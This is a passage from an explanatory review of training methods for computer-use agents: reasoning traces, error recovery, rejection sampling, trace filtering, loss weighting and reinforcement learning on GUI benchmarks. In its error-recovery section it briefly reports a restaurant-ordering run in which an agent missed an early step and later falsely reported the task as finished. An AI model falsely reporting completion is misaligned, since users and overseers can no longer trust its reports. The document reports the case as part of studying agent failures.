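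The agent changed its plan, but it never identified the fourth step as the mistake in its thoughts. It began all 14 thoughts after the first by accepting the result of the previous step, and in the thought after the mistake, it called the Web Store "a good start". The training data may encourage this habit, because most recorded steps are correct, and for those the reflector only describes what changed.

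In their study of errors, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are still poor at noticing mistakes. An agent may insert text one character away from the right place and judge the edit correct. It may also keep repeating an ineffective click until it runs out of steps.

### Training on the agent's own mistakes

The mistakes in AgentNet are human ones, and an agent may make different mistakes. Qin and colleagues therefore collected errors from *UI-TARS* itself. They ran the agent on virtual computers and had annotators find the step where it went wrong. The annotators then wrote two kinds of correction:

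- For error correction, they replaced the wrong thought and action with the right ones.
- For post-reflection, they left the mistake in place and wrote the next thought and action. The thought had to acknowledge the mistake, and the action had to start repairing it.

For example, an agent trying to bookmark a page may close it by accident. In the error-correction example, the agent clicks the bookmark button instead of closing the page. In the post-reflection example, it reopens the page to try again. As in *OPENCUA*, the supervised loss covers only the corrected steps, and the mistake appears only as context.

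Each correction also has a wrong counterpart, which supervised fine-tuning ignores. Qin and colleagues therefore add a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Let s be the situation, a⁺ the corrected action and a⁻ the agent's original action. With p₀ as the model before this stage, the loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log (p(a⁺ | s) / p₀(a⁺ | s)) − β log (p(a⁻ | s) / p₀(a⁻ | s)) ) ]

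Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from p₀. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an action has become since the stage began. The loss falls when the corrected action gains probability relative to the original one, so the model learns both to copy corrections and to avoid specific mistakes.

This method needs people to find and correct the errors, and each post-reflection example covers only the step right after a mistake.

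### Errors that surface many steps later

In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), agents that had made an error did better when researchers returned them to a good earlier state than when researchers reset the environment, which is the simplest response. An agent working alone has to get back to such a state itself, which usually requires noticing the error.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,216 cases built from real failures on OSWorld. Each case places an agent in a run that has already gone wrong, immediately after the mistake or up to five steps later. OpenCUA-32B mentioned the error in 50.3% of cases. It completed 45.5% of the tasks when it took over immediately, but 25.9% when it took over five steps later.

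Mentioning an error is only loosely related to recovering from it. A system that combined GPT-5.1 with a separate grounding model mentioned the error in 34.6% of cases, yet completed 55.8% of the tasks when it took over immediately. Some agents may correct a mistake without mentioning it, or get past it by luck.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) studied longer tasks that often involve several applications. It classified the original mistake in 619 failed runs by six agents and found that 57.3% were planning or perception errors, such as using records from the wrong year. In AgentNet, 84.3% of the original mistakes were execution errors, such as a click in the wrong place. A person's misplaced click usually shows on the next screen, but in the agents' runs, 78.1% of the errors became visible only three or more steps later, and the median delay was 17 steps.

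In one of these runs, the user wanted his usual order from a restaurant. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became clear only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The *OPENCUA* reflector compares the screenshots before and after a single action, so it could easily miss an error like this if the screen looked reasonable at the time.

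*Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (June 2026) trains agents to continue from partway through tasks they usually fail. The agent first works on such a task for 1 to 20 steps. The same model then continues with a written guide to the task, which Gemini 3 Pro has prepared from earlier successes and failures. The guide contains a suggested plan, the important parts of the interface, common traps and a way to check that the task is complete.

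If the model completes the task, the steps after the takeover become training targets. The earlier steps remain as context, and the guide is removed. Training on the earlier steps too gave worse results, which supports leaving likely mistakes out of the loss. The table gives success rates before and after several rounds of training. The recovery column covers 142 tasks that the original agent had failed. Each model took over partway through these tasks, without a guide.

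| Base model | OSWorld-Verified | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% → 55.1% | 18.9% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.9% → 58.4% | 18.8% → 50.3% |

The training mix also included successful runs by stronger models, so the recovery data doesn't account for the whole improvement. In the first round of training on the 8B model, using the guide raised the OSWorld-Verified score from 39.9% to 45.7%.

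Hu and colleagues used a similar method with hints about the mistake. They restarted failed runs at different points after the original error and told the model which step had gone wrong. If the model still failed, they added the conflicting evidence and the affected data to the hint. They kept the continuations that completed the task, removed the hints, and trained the model on them. The training set has 8,577 trajectories, averaging 60 steps each.

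After training, the model noticed 35.2% of errors in new tasks, up from 19.9%. Its average score for meeting the tasks' requirements rose from 5.0% to 16.1%, which is still low. Training also helped on ordinary tasks that started without an error. On MyPCBench, a test of everyday computer work, the model completed 24.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, up from 9.2%.

These recovery traces share a weakness with post-hoc rationales because the model had access to the mistake's location when it wrote them. Some traces may therefore include errors that can't be detected from the agent's history, and training on them could teach the agent to report mistakes without evidence.

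## Thoughts sampled before the action is known

A developer can keep hindsight out of the data by sampling thoughts from a model without giving it the recorded action. This is a form of rejection sampling, in which a program draws many candidates and discards those that fail a test.

For a step in an existing recording, the procedure is:

1. Give the model the instruction, the history and the current screenshot, but not the recorded action.
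2. Have it write a thought followed by an action, and repeat this several times.
3. Compare each action with the recorded one. A click usually counts as a match if it lands close enough to the recorded point.
4. Keep a thought whose action matches. If there is none, leave the step out or get a thought for it in another way.
5. Train the model on the thoughts and actions that remain, and, if desired, repeat the process with the improved model.

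When there is no recording, the model can carry out its own actions in a live environment. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then replaces the comparison in the third step.

### STaR and its fallback

The procedure comes from research on text-only models. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and ten example questions with written reasoning. The model answered every question in a training set, writing its reasoning before each answer. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and had the fine-tuned model answer the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

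This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With c as the reasoning, a as the model's answer and a* as the correct one, the expected reward J has the gradient

∇J = E[ 1(a = a*) · ∇ log p(c, a | x) ]

The term 1(a = a*) equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise, so wrong answers contribute nothing. Training therefore reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct samples.

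The weakness is that a question the model never answers correctly never enters the training data. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint from the training example. This fallback, which they call rationalization, produces post-hoc rationales, but only for questions where sampling has failed.

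On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on the answers alone. Training on sampled reasoning raised the score to 68.8%, and adding the fallback raised it to 72.5%. In the final round, the fallback supplied reasoning for only 8.5% of the training questions. On school mathematics problems, the fallback raised the score only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%. Hindsight can thus help a model learn to answer questions it had been getting wrong, but these results don't show that hindsight produces better reasoning.

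### Thought bootstrapping in UI-TARS

Qin and colleagues applied the method to GUI agents and called it thought bootstrapping. They had already used the ActRe approach to write post-hoc rationales for their recordings, but they were concerned that such a rationale can match the action superficially while leaving out the reasoning that would lead someone to choose it.

An early version of UI-TARS therefore generated several thought-action pairs for a step without seeing the recorded action. The researchers then selected a thought whose action matched the recorded one. Each attempt included the thoughts from earlier steps as context, so a missing thought at one step would affect the next. The thoughts already written for every step in the post-hoc stage could fill such gaps.

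Another advantage of sampling from an early version of the same agent is that its thoughts are probably closer than GPT-4o's or Claude's to the ones the agent will write and act on in use. However, a weaker model's actions match the recorded ones less often.

Qin and colleagues argue that the selected thoughts have a causal connection to the action. The matching test shows only that the right action followed the thought. The model might have chosen the same action after a different thought or none at all.

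The researchers also had UI-TARS attempt new tasks on hundreds of virtual computers, where there was no recording to match. Simple rules removed runs with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that changed nothing. A vision-language model then scored the remaining runs, and the researchers discarded those with low scores. For some of the rest, annotators found the first error and kept only the steps before it. The agent trained on the steps that were kept, then made the next batch of attempts. Cutting a run at its first error saves useful steps from failed tasks but leaves fewer examples from late in a task.

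### How hard steps drop out

Suppose each attempt at a step has a 20% chance of matching the recorded action, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all eight attempts miss is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁸ ≈ 0.83

So eight attempts recover most steps of this difficulty. If each attempt has only a 2% chance of matching, eight attempts produce a match 15% of the time, and the developer would need about 88 to raise that to 83%.

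Suppose a dataset has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard steps, with match rates of 70%, 20% and 2%. After eight attempts at each step, the developer has a matching thought for nearly all the easy steps, 83 of the medium ones and 15 of the hard ones. Hard steps fall from a third of the data to less than 8%. If the developer keeps every matching thought instead of one per step, hard steps make up about 2% of the examples, because easy steps produce many matches each.

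The match rate alone doesn't show whether dropping a step matters. Dropping a step may remove an example the agent needed, but it improves the data if the person clicked the wrong thing. The recorded action may also be one of several that work, as with the Insert menu and the table icon in the slide example.

### Right actions after wrong thoughts

Rejection sampling tests only the action, so a bad thought can pass. An agent might write, "The Insert menu lists all the slides, so I will use it to find Features", and then click Insert. The slide is already open and the menu doesn't list slides, but the click matches the recorded action, so the thought enters the training data.

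How often unsound thoughts pass the test depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. On a five-option question, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Suppose 30% of a model's thoughts are sound, a sound thought leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one does no better than guessing. Out of 100 samples, 27 sound and 14 unsound thoughts pass, so about a third of those that pass are unsound. If only 5% of the thoughts are sound, as might happen on a hard question, the unsound share rises to about 81%.

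Many screens have one obvious next step, such as clicking OK in a dialog with a single button. A model can often find that step from the screenshot and the instruction alone, so nearly any thought can precede the right action, even though a random click on a large screen almost never hits the right button.

Zelikman and colleagues found several kinds of bad reasoning behind the model's correct answers. In one, the model wrote that the answer must have a certain property, then that its chosen option had that property, without explaining why. The equivalent for a GUI agent would be "I need to insert a table, so I will click the item that inserts tables", which could precede almost any click.

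Taking more samples can make this worse. Zelikman and colleagues normally used the model's single most likely output. As an alternative to the fallback, they sampled more often at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more varied. This produced more correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained without the fallback. In arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless.

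Making 88 attempts at a hard step can recover a valuable example, but a match that appears only once in those attempts is more likely to be an accident. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out bad reasoning in tasks where guessing often succeeds.

### Learning from a stronger agent's runs

Developers can record a stronger agent's runs instead of sampling from the agent they are training. In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's computer-use-preview model attempt 1,326 tasks on live websites, 16 times each. They used GPT-4o to judge which of the roughly 21,000 runs had succeeded and kept those 13,300, which contain about 100,000 steps.

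A successful run can still contain mistaken steps, so OpenAI's o4-mini graded each step from 0 to 10. It received the task, the actions so far and the annotated screenshots, with an enlarged crop around the target. It described the screen, judged whether the action helped, and predicted the results of three alternatives. It lowered the score if one alternative was clearly better. For example, scrolling down when the answer was already visible would lose points, even though it does no harm.

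The researchers trained only on steps that scored above 5 but kept the other steps in the history, as in *OPENCUA*. Fewer than half of the steps in the successful runs passed. This filter reduced the training data from 97,000 steps to 46,000 and raised average success on ten websites in WebVoyager, a test on live sites, from 29.9% to 39.6%.

A separate test kept the amount of data at 100,000 steps and varied the passing score. On WebVoyager, the smaller of the two agents succeeded 29.7% of the time with a passing score of 2, 43.3% with 5 and 42.5% with 8. Removing the worst steps helped a great deal, but a stricter passing score brought no clear benefit and required many more runs.

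The grader makes many mistakes. He and colleagues graded 100 random steps by hand and agreed with o4-mini on 73. Of the 47 steps that o4-mini accepted, they rejected 11, nearly a quarter. The model also rejected 16 steps that they accepted, mostly because it was harsher on reasonable exploration. Training data filtered this way may contain too few examples of an agent looking around an unfamiliar page.

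WebSTAR's thoughts, however, are post-hoc rationales. The computer-use-preview model chose the actions but returned no reasoning, so another model wrote a thought for each action afterwards. Each thought describes the relevant part of the screen, explains how the action serves the task, and ends with an instruction for the action. The scores are for the actions, so a high score is not evidence that the thought is accurate.

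He and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model called StepRM on 200,000 of o4-mini's grades, to make grading cheaper. The smaller agent scored 35.4% on WebVoyager when StepRM filtered its training steps, compared with 38.4% when o4-mini did and 27.0% without step filtering. The larger agent scored about the same with either grader. Because StepRM learned from o4-mini's grades, it may have learned the same bias against exploration.

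Wang and colleagues trained OpenCUA-72B partly on 8,000 Ubuntu trajectories that they collected with a stronger system, which combined OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with a separate grounding model, Jedi. They designed the reasoning text in these trajectories to be short and to focus on the most useful content, especially reflection.

The o3 runs were used only in the second training stage, which used 16 billion tokens after a first stage of 250 billion. The first stage was meant to teach a wide range of behaviour, including long reflective thoughts, and the second to make the thoughts more compact. OpenCUA-72B completed 45.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 34.8% for OpenCUA-32B. The larger model was also trained on more human recordings and had more than twice as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much the o3 runs contributed.

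A stronger agent produces successful examples of tasks that the smaller agent would almost never complete. But the data still leaves out tasks the stronger agent can't do, and the smaller agent may copy thoughts that depend on knowledge it doesn't have.

### Letting the writer reject the recorded action

*GUI-Libra* combined hindsight with blind sampling. Yang and colleagues began with about 170,000 steps from public phone and web recordings and had GPT-4.1 write the traces. They showed it the recorded action as a reference, with a small red circle around the target. It had to give reasons based on the screen and the task, without citing the reference or the circle, which the researchers called "outcomes of hindsight".

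GPT-4.1 was free to choose a different action, and it also wrote a description of the target, such as "the Insert menu at the top of the window". The coordinates still came from the original recording, so a change of action could leave the text pointing to one element and the click to another. Two automatic checks looked for such mismatches and for errors in the recordings:

- Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, predicted the action ten times without seeing the recorded one. The researchers dropped the step if fewer than three predictions matched the record.
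- Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model in the same family, read the description of the target and drew a box around that element on the screenshot. The researchers dropped the step if the recorded click fell outside the box.

Suppose the person meant to open Insert but clicked Format. If GPT-4.1 concludes that Insert is the right choice, the box will surround Insert and the recorded click will fall outside it. If GPT-4.1 instead follows the red circle and makes up a reason for opening Format, the click will pass the box check. The first check should then catch the mistake, because few blind predictions would choose Format for this task.

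The first check uses blind sampling to decide which steps to keep, while the thoughts themselves come from GPT-4.1. It is also much stricter than asking for one match in eight attempts. The table compares the two rules for steps of different difficulty, assuming independent attempts:

| Chance of a match per attempt | At least 1 match in 8 | At least 3 matches in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | over 99% | over 99% |
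| 50% | over 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 32% |
| 5% | 34% | 1% |
| 2% | 15% | 0.1% |

The strict rule protects well against faulty recordings, which are common. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl's steps have a wrong action type or wrong coordinates. But the rule also removes nearly every correct step that is hard for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 could have written a good trace for some of those steps, because it was given the recorded action.

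Together, the checks kept 81,000 steps, a little under half of the original data. A 3-billion-parameter model given supervised training on the filtered data was 4.5 percentage points more accurate on AndroidControl's high-level tasks than one trained on the unfiltered data. The share of steps with at least one correct answer in four attempts was 6.3 points higher. The test has 398 steps, so the accuracy gain is about 18 more correct steps.

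This gain is on a static benchmark, where a filter that keeps steps on which another model agrees with the record may help more than it would on live tasks. The result also covers both checks together, and neither examines the reasoning, so a trace with a false explanation still passes if it names the right target.

### Recording people as they think aloud

People can also give their reasons before the result of an action is known, by speaking while they work. Annotators for UI-TARS-2, the successor to UI-TARS, had to explain their reasoning aloud while they recorded their tasks, according to He and colleagues. This gives the developer the person's own account of their reasons, which a model writing afterwards can only guess at. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) also describes reinforcement learning over many steps and merging separately trained agents, so the finished agent's scores can't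 be used to measure how much the spoken reasoning helped.

Long before GUI agents existed, usability researchers used this method to find out where people get confused, asking them to think aloud while using a website. In *Enriching Verbal Feedback from Usability Testing* (2023), researchers transcribed such speech automatically and used mouse movements and eye tracking to link it to parts of the page. A training pipeline would similarly need to link each remark to the right click. Mouse data is easy to collect but varies a lot between people, while eye tracking can be expensive and is harder to do remotely.

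Automatic transcription has made larger collections practical. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and Prystawski (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, in which players combine numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Their software transcribed the speech and turned it into a graph of the options each player considered, and its output agreed moderately with that of human coders. The graphs can include options a player considered and gave up, which a log of clicks would miss.

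Spoken reasoning would still need checking and editing before an agent could learn from it. People may skip steps that seem obvious, or mention a plan only after they have started to carry it out. Human explanations are also not always better than a model's. When Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for correct answers, the workers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's explanations to ones people had written for an earlier dataset. The researchers took this as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people, not that the model reasoned as well as a person.

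## How traces enter the training loss, and why long ones can spoil clicking

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a long trace outweighs the click that follows it, because every token counts equally. Suppose a step has 210 tokens of thought (the average in Yang and colleagues' *GUI-Libra* data), 40 tokens for the action type, a short description and the target, and 10 for the click coordinates. The thought then gets about 81% of the weight in the loss, and the coordinates get about 4%. If the model gets slightly better at writing thoughts and slightly worse at clicking, the total loss can still fall.

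Token counts probably overstate how much the trace outweighs the click in the loss. Much of a trace is predictable wording, which adds little to the loss once the model has learned it.

### Longer responses and less accurate clicks

Yang and colleagues measured how accuracy varies with response length on ScreenSpot-V2, which has 1,269 items. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on their traces and had them reason before giving a point. They sampled at a high temperature to get responses of many lengths, then sorted these into 30-token bins. Accuracy fell as responses got longer for both the original and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning also produced many responses of more than 250 tokens, where accuracy was especially poor.

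A model may write more when the target is hard to find, so this pattern alone doesn't show that length causes the errors. In *UI-R1*, Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that their phone agent's accuracy fell as its answers got longer, and took this as a sign that the questions with longer answers were harder.

A second experiment by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same steps and tested all three versions on the same items, so item difficulty can't explain the differences in their scores. The version that learned only to turn a description of the target into coordinates did a little better than the original model. The version that learned actions without traces did slightly worse than the original, and the version that learned the full traces did much worse.

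The imbalance in the loss is one likely cause, but there may be others, since the original models also clicked less accurately after long responses. A trace can name the wrong element, and the model may then click what the text names. In the slide example, an agent that compares several menus at length may name Format and click there. The text may also draw the model's attention away from the screenshot. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) grouped test items by number of image tokens and found that, within each group, a higher proportion of text went with lower accuracy, though this is also only a correlation.

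### Giving the click more weight

Yang and colleagues changed the training in two ways, and call the result action-aware supervised fine-tuning. The first change gives more weight to the tokens that determine what the computer does. Let c be the trace, g the coordinates and a the rest of the action, and let |c|, |g| and |a| be their lengths in tokens. With x as the context, the loss is

L = −E[ ( log p(c | x) + α log p(a | x, c) + γ log p(g | x, c, a) ) / ( |c| + α|a| + γ|g| ) ]

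The first term in the numerator trains the model to write the trace. The second trains it to choose the action after the trace, and α sets the weight of each action token. The third, with weight γ, trains it to give the coordinates after the trace and action. The denominator is the weighted length of the example, so a long example doesn't count more than a short one.

Setting both weights, α and γ, to 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning. Making both very large is close to training without traces, and making γ much larger than α is close to training on coordinates alone. Yang and colleagues normally use α = 2 and γ = 4.

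The second change adds a copy of every example without its trace, so the model also learns to act directly. The prompt then determines whether the agent reasons before acting. The *OPENCUA* models also learn from several levels of text for the same step, but Yang and colleagues tested whether the mixture keeps long traces from harming clicking.

For the step with 210, 40 and 10 tokens, the weight divides as follows:

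| Example | Thought | Rest of the action | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trace, equal weights | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| With trace, weights of 2 and 4 | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Without trace, equal weights | none | 80% | 20% |
| Without trace, weights of 2 and 4 | none | 67% | 33% |

Averaged over both copies of the step, the coordinates get about 12% of the weight with mixing alone and about 23% with mixing and weighting together.

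The next table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 after each addition to the training, with reasoning switched on or off in the prompt. The last row adds reinforcement learning.

| Training | 3B, on | 3B, off | 7B, on | 7B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on traces | 73.4% | not tested | 79.0% | not tested |
| Plus direct-action examples | 73.8% | 79.4% | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| Plus weighting | 76.2% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 86.8% |
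| Plus reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 83.2% | 89.3% | 88.5% |

Mixing and weighting each helped, but before reinforcement learning the agents still clicked better without reasoning, by 4.8 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. The models in the first row trained on each traced example twice, while the others went through the doubled dataset once and so trained on each trace only once. Part of the benefit of mixing may therefore come from training less on traces.

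The changes also helped on live tasks. Of 115 AndroidWorld tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model completed 6 (5.2%) after plain fine-tuning, 13 (11.3%) with mixing, and 15 (13.0%) with both mixing and weighting. Weighting may matter less for newer base models. Yang and colleagues set both weights to 1 for GUI-Libra-4B, which is built on Qwen3-VL. Its final AndroidWorld score was 42.6%, the same as that of the 8-billion-parameter version trained with the usual weights.

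### Reinforcement learning on single steps

Most of this work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model receives one recorded step and answers it several times. A program scores each answer, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If answer k gets reward rₖ, its advantage is

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

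Suppose the agent answers the Insert step eight times and hits the menu twice, with a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. If all eight answers hit or all miss, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the step. The algorithm also limits how much one update can change an answer's probability.

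In *GUI-Libra*, a tenth of the reward is for format and the rest is for the action. The agent gets the format part if its answer has the required tags and software can parse the action. The action part is the product of three checks, so failing any of them gives zero:

- The type of action must match the recording.
- Any typed text must overlap sufficiently with the recorded text.
- The click must fall inside the box around the recorded target.

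The reward requires a trace to be present but doesn't depend on its content. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces whatever the model wrote before a successful click. An incorrect trace can therefore receive the full reward, just as it can pass rejection sampling. Some developers add a separate reward for agreement between the trace and the action.

Reinforcement learning can still improve clicking after a long trace, because the model practises clicking after its own traces, as it will in use, and because the reward accepts any point on the target. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) points out that supervised training usually teaches a model to predict the target's exact centre, and so penalises other clicks that would work equally well.

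After this stage, reasoning no longer reduced accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter agent scored 89.3% with reasoning and 88.5% without it, a difference of about ten items that could be due to chance. Its reasoning responses were no shorter, averaging 176 tokens compared with 170 before. Yang and colleagues used 40,000 steps from multi-step tasks and no separate grounding data, so the improvement came from practice at whole decisions.

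The comparison between reasoning on and off is less reliable for the larger model, because some of its answers may have contained reasoning even with reasoning off. Its answers in that mode averaged 124 tokens, up from 76 before reinforcement learning. The smaller model's answers averaged 59 tokens with reasoning off and 207 with it on, and its accuracy was almost identical in both modes.

Reinforcement learning may have done little more than repair the damage from fine-tuning. Savarese and colleagues list the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 88.8% on ScreenSpot-V2, close to the finished agent's score. Lu and colleagues list the same model at 82.6%, so results from different research groups are hard to compare. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 92.1% before their training to 90.7% after all of it.

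### Training agents to click without thinking

Before *GUI-Libra*, several groups had concluded that thinking was unnecessary or even harmful for grounding. Most of them started with the approach of DeepSeek-R1, a text model that learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning with simple rule-based rewards.

Lu and colleagues trained UI-R1 from Qwen2.5-VL-3B on only 136 phone tasks, with rewards for action type, click position and format. They initially required the model to reason before answering, because the untrained model had scored about 6% better on ScreenSpot when it did. The trained agent reached 83.3% on that test. Most of the training examples were clicks from the test's phone section, though, so its scores on desktop and web screens are better evidence.

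They then built a faster version on 2,000 examples, in two stages. In the first, the reward favoured short correct answers, with a length budget for each question:

budget = p × (average length of correct answers) + (1 − p) × (maximum length)

Here p is the proportion of the model's sampled answers that were correct. An easy question gets a budget near the usual length of a correct answer, and a hard one gets a budget near the maximum. In the second stage, the researchers removed the thinking.

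This version scored 89.5% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 33.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. A version that wrote long thoughts throughout training scored 85.7% and 29.8%, and one that wrote none scored 86.4% and 32.1%. On ScreenSpot-V2, training without thoughts gained 0.7 points over training with long ones. Training with short thoughts first and then dropping them gained another 3.1 points, so traces may help a model learn to click even if it doesn't write them when it is used.

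*GUI-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with one set of actions for different platforms. Zhou and colleagues list it as a model that keeps the thinking step and was trained with GRPO on 3,000 examples. Its 3-billion-parameter version found 64.8% of the desktop icons in ScreenSpot, compared with 80.7% for GUI-G1-3B, which answers directly. Thinking is unlikely to explain most of this gap, because InfiGUI-R1-3B, which also thinks first, found 77.1%.

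Zhou and colleagues built GUI-G1 after examining InfiGUI-R1, whose accuracy on ScreenSpot fell as its reasoning got longer, especially when the target was text. Instead of telling the model to think, they simply asked it for the target's location.

They also corrected a bias in GRPO. The standard formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a 200-token wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty per token that a 50-token wrong answer with the same advantage gets. During training, wrong answers grew longer and correct ones shorter. Dividing by a constant instead raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.2%.

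The finished GUI-G1-3B scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro after training on 17,000 examples. InfiGUI-R1-3B scored 87.5% and 35.7% after training on 32,000. But GUI-G1 also used a different reward that discouraged boxes of the wrong size, and it gave small targets more weight, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agent gained from not thinking.

GTA1 provides a more direct test. Its planner, a large general model, proposes several actions at each step, and a judge picks one. A separate grounding model then turns a proposal such as "click the blue button" into coordinates. Savarese and colleagues trained this grounding model with GRPO and a reward of 1 for any click inside the target. They also trained a version that had to think before giving coordinates. The table compares their results with those for UI-R1 and GUI-Libra. OSWorld-G tests grounding on Linux desktop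 screens.

| Model | Test | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1, 3B | ScreenSpot-V2 | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| UI-R1, 3B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 29.8% | 32.1% |
| GTA1, 7B | ScreenSpot-V2 | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| GTA1, 7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 46.9% | 50.1% |
| GTA1, 7B | OSWorld-G | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| GUI-Libra, 7B | ScreenSpot-V2 | 89.3% | 88.5% |

The UI-R1 and GTA1 rows compare separately trained versions, while the GUI-Libra row compares two prompts for one model. On ScreenSpot-V2, all differences are under a point. Thinking lowers scores more on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the screens are larger and the targets smaller. Savarese and colleagues noticed that their two versions often succeeded on different items, which they attribute to unstable training.

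GUI-Libra's result supports Lu and colleagues' view that an agent doesn't need reasoning for simple grounding. But it counts against the broader claim that reasoning makes grounding worse, because an agent can write about 200 tokens before clicking and be just as accurate if its training rewards the click. The result covers only ScreenSpot-V2, so long traces may still reduce click accuracy on the dense professional screens of ScreenSpot-Pro.

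A planner chooses the target for GTA1's grounding model, and the ScreenSpot instructions describe the target. An agent that works alone has to choose the target itself. Savarese and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on AndroidControl and gave it the goal and the earlier steps. Thinking made little difference to its grounding on recorded screens, but raised its success rate on AndroidWorld from 39% to 44%, or about six more tasks.

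Reasoning can also help when the instruction takes some working out. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) compares instructions that name the target with ones that describe its position relative to another element, such as "the button to the left of the search box". Reasoning sometimes misled models when the instruction named the target, but improved their accuracy when it described a relative position. The effect of traces may also depend on which parts of the model the training changes. In *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025), traces improved a small agent when training changed only its language component, but made little difference when training also changed its vision component.

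Some developers now adjust the amount of thinking to the task. *UI-AGILE* (2025) gives grounding examples the highest reward when the thought's length falls within a set range, and it sets no length limit for other actions. *LookAgain* (2026) uses thoughts to correct a click before the agent makes it. The model guesses a position, looks at part of the screen with its guess marked, and tries again. If the first guess is wrong, supervised training excludes both that guess and the thought before it from the loss. For later wrong guesses, it excludes only the coordinates and keeps the thought, because the model wrote that thought after seeing where its previous guess landed.

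### When several actions are right

A description such as "the Insert menu" usually has one correct target, but a step in a longer task may have several correct actions, such as the Insert menu and the table icon in the slide example. This is the source of the partial verifiability that Yang and colleagues describe. By their definition, a reward is partially verifiable if a positive score guarantees that the action was valid but a zero doesn't show that it was invalid. They use this definition to derive a lower limit on an agent's success in live tasks:

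J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

J is the probability of completing the task, and H is the maximum number of steps. M is the probability that the agent chooses the recorded action on a recorded screen, which is what a static benchmark measures. η is the probability that it chooses a different valid action. C measures how far the situations the agent reaches differ from those in the recordings. It is 1 if situations occur equally often in both, and it grows if the agent reaches situations that are rare in the recordings.

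If training only moves the agent from the table icon to the Insert menu, M rises and η falls by the same amount. The static score improves, but the agent is no better at the task. The formula is more useful for identifying what can make static scores differ from live ones than for making predictions about current agents, because in a 20-step task the limit is above zero only if fewer than 5% of the agent's actions are invalid.

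Because of this analysis, Yang and colleagues kept GRPO's penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the agent's output probabilities differ from those of the model before reinforcement learning. Many other papers, including GUI-G1 and GTA1, omit this penalty. The penalty discourages the agent from drifting into unfamiliar situations and from giving up valid actions that don't match the recording.

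Training rewards were nearly the same with and without the penalty. Without it, performance on AndroidControl and AndroidWorld fell while the training reward kept rising, and the agents' choices became much less varied.

The penalty made static scores better predictors of live ones. Across saved versions of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter agents, the correlation between AndroidControl and AndroidWorld scores was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. These figures combine agents of two sizes, so part of each correlation may reflect the larger model doing better on both tests.

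A light penalty (coefficient 0.001) raised the smaller agent's accuracy on AndroidControl's high-level tasks from 49.8% to 55.8%. Its success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 21.7% to 25.2%, a gain of only four tasks. With a coefficient of 0.05, AndroidWorld success fell to 20.0%, so the coefficient needs tuning. The evidence that the penalty stabilises training is stronger than the evidence for its effect on the final score on live tasks.

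Grounding doesn't seem to need the penalty. Yang and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL models on 40,000 grounding examples, and accuracy rose steadily, then levelled off after about 200 updates without collapsing. Scores on ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro followed each other even more closely without the penalty. This fits their explanation, since each example has one step and usually one correct target.

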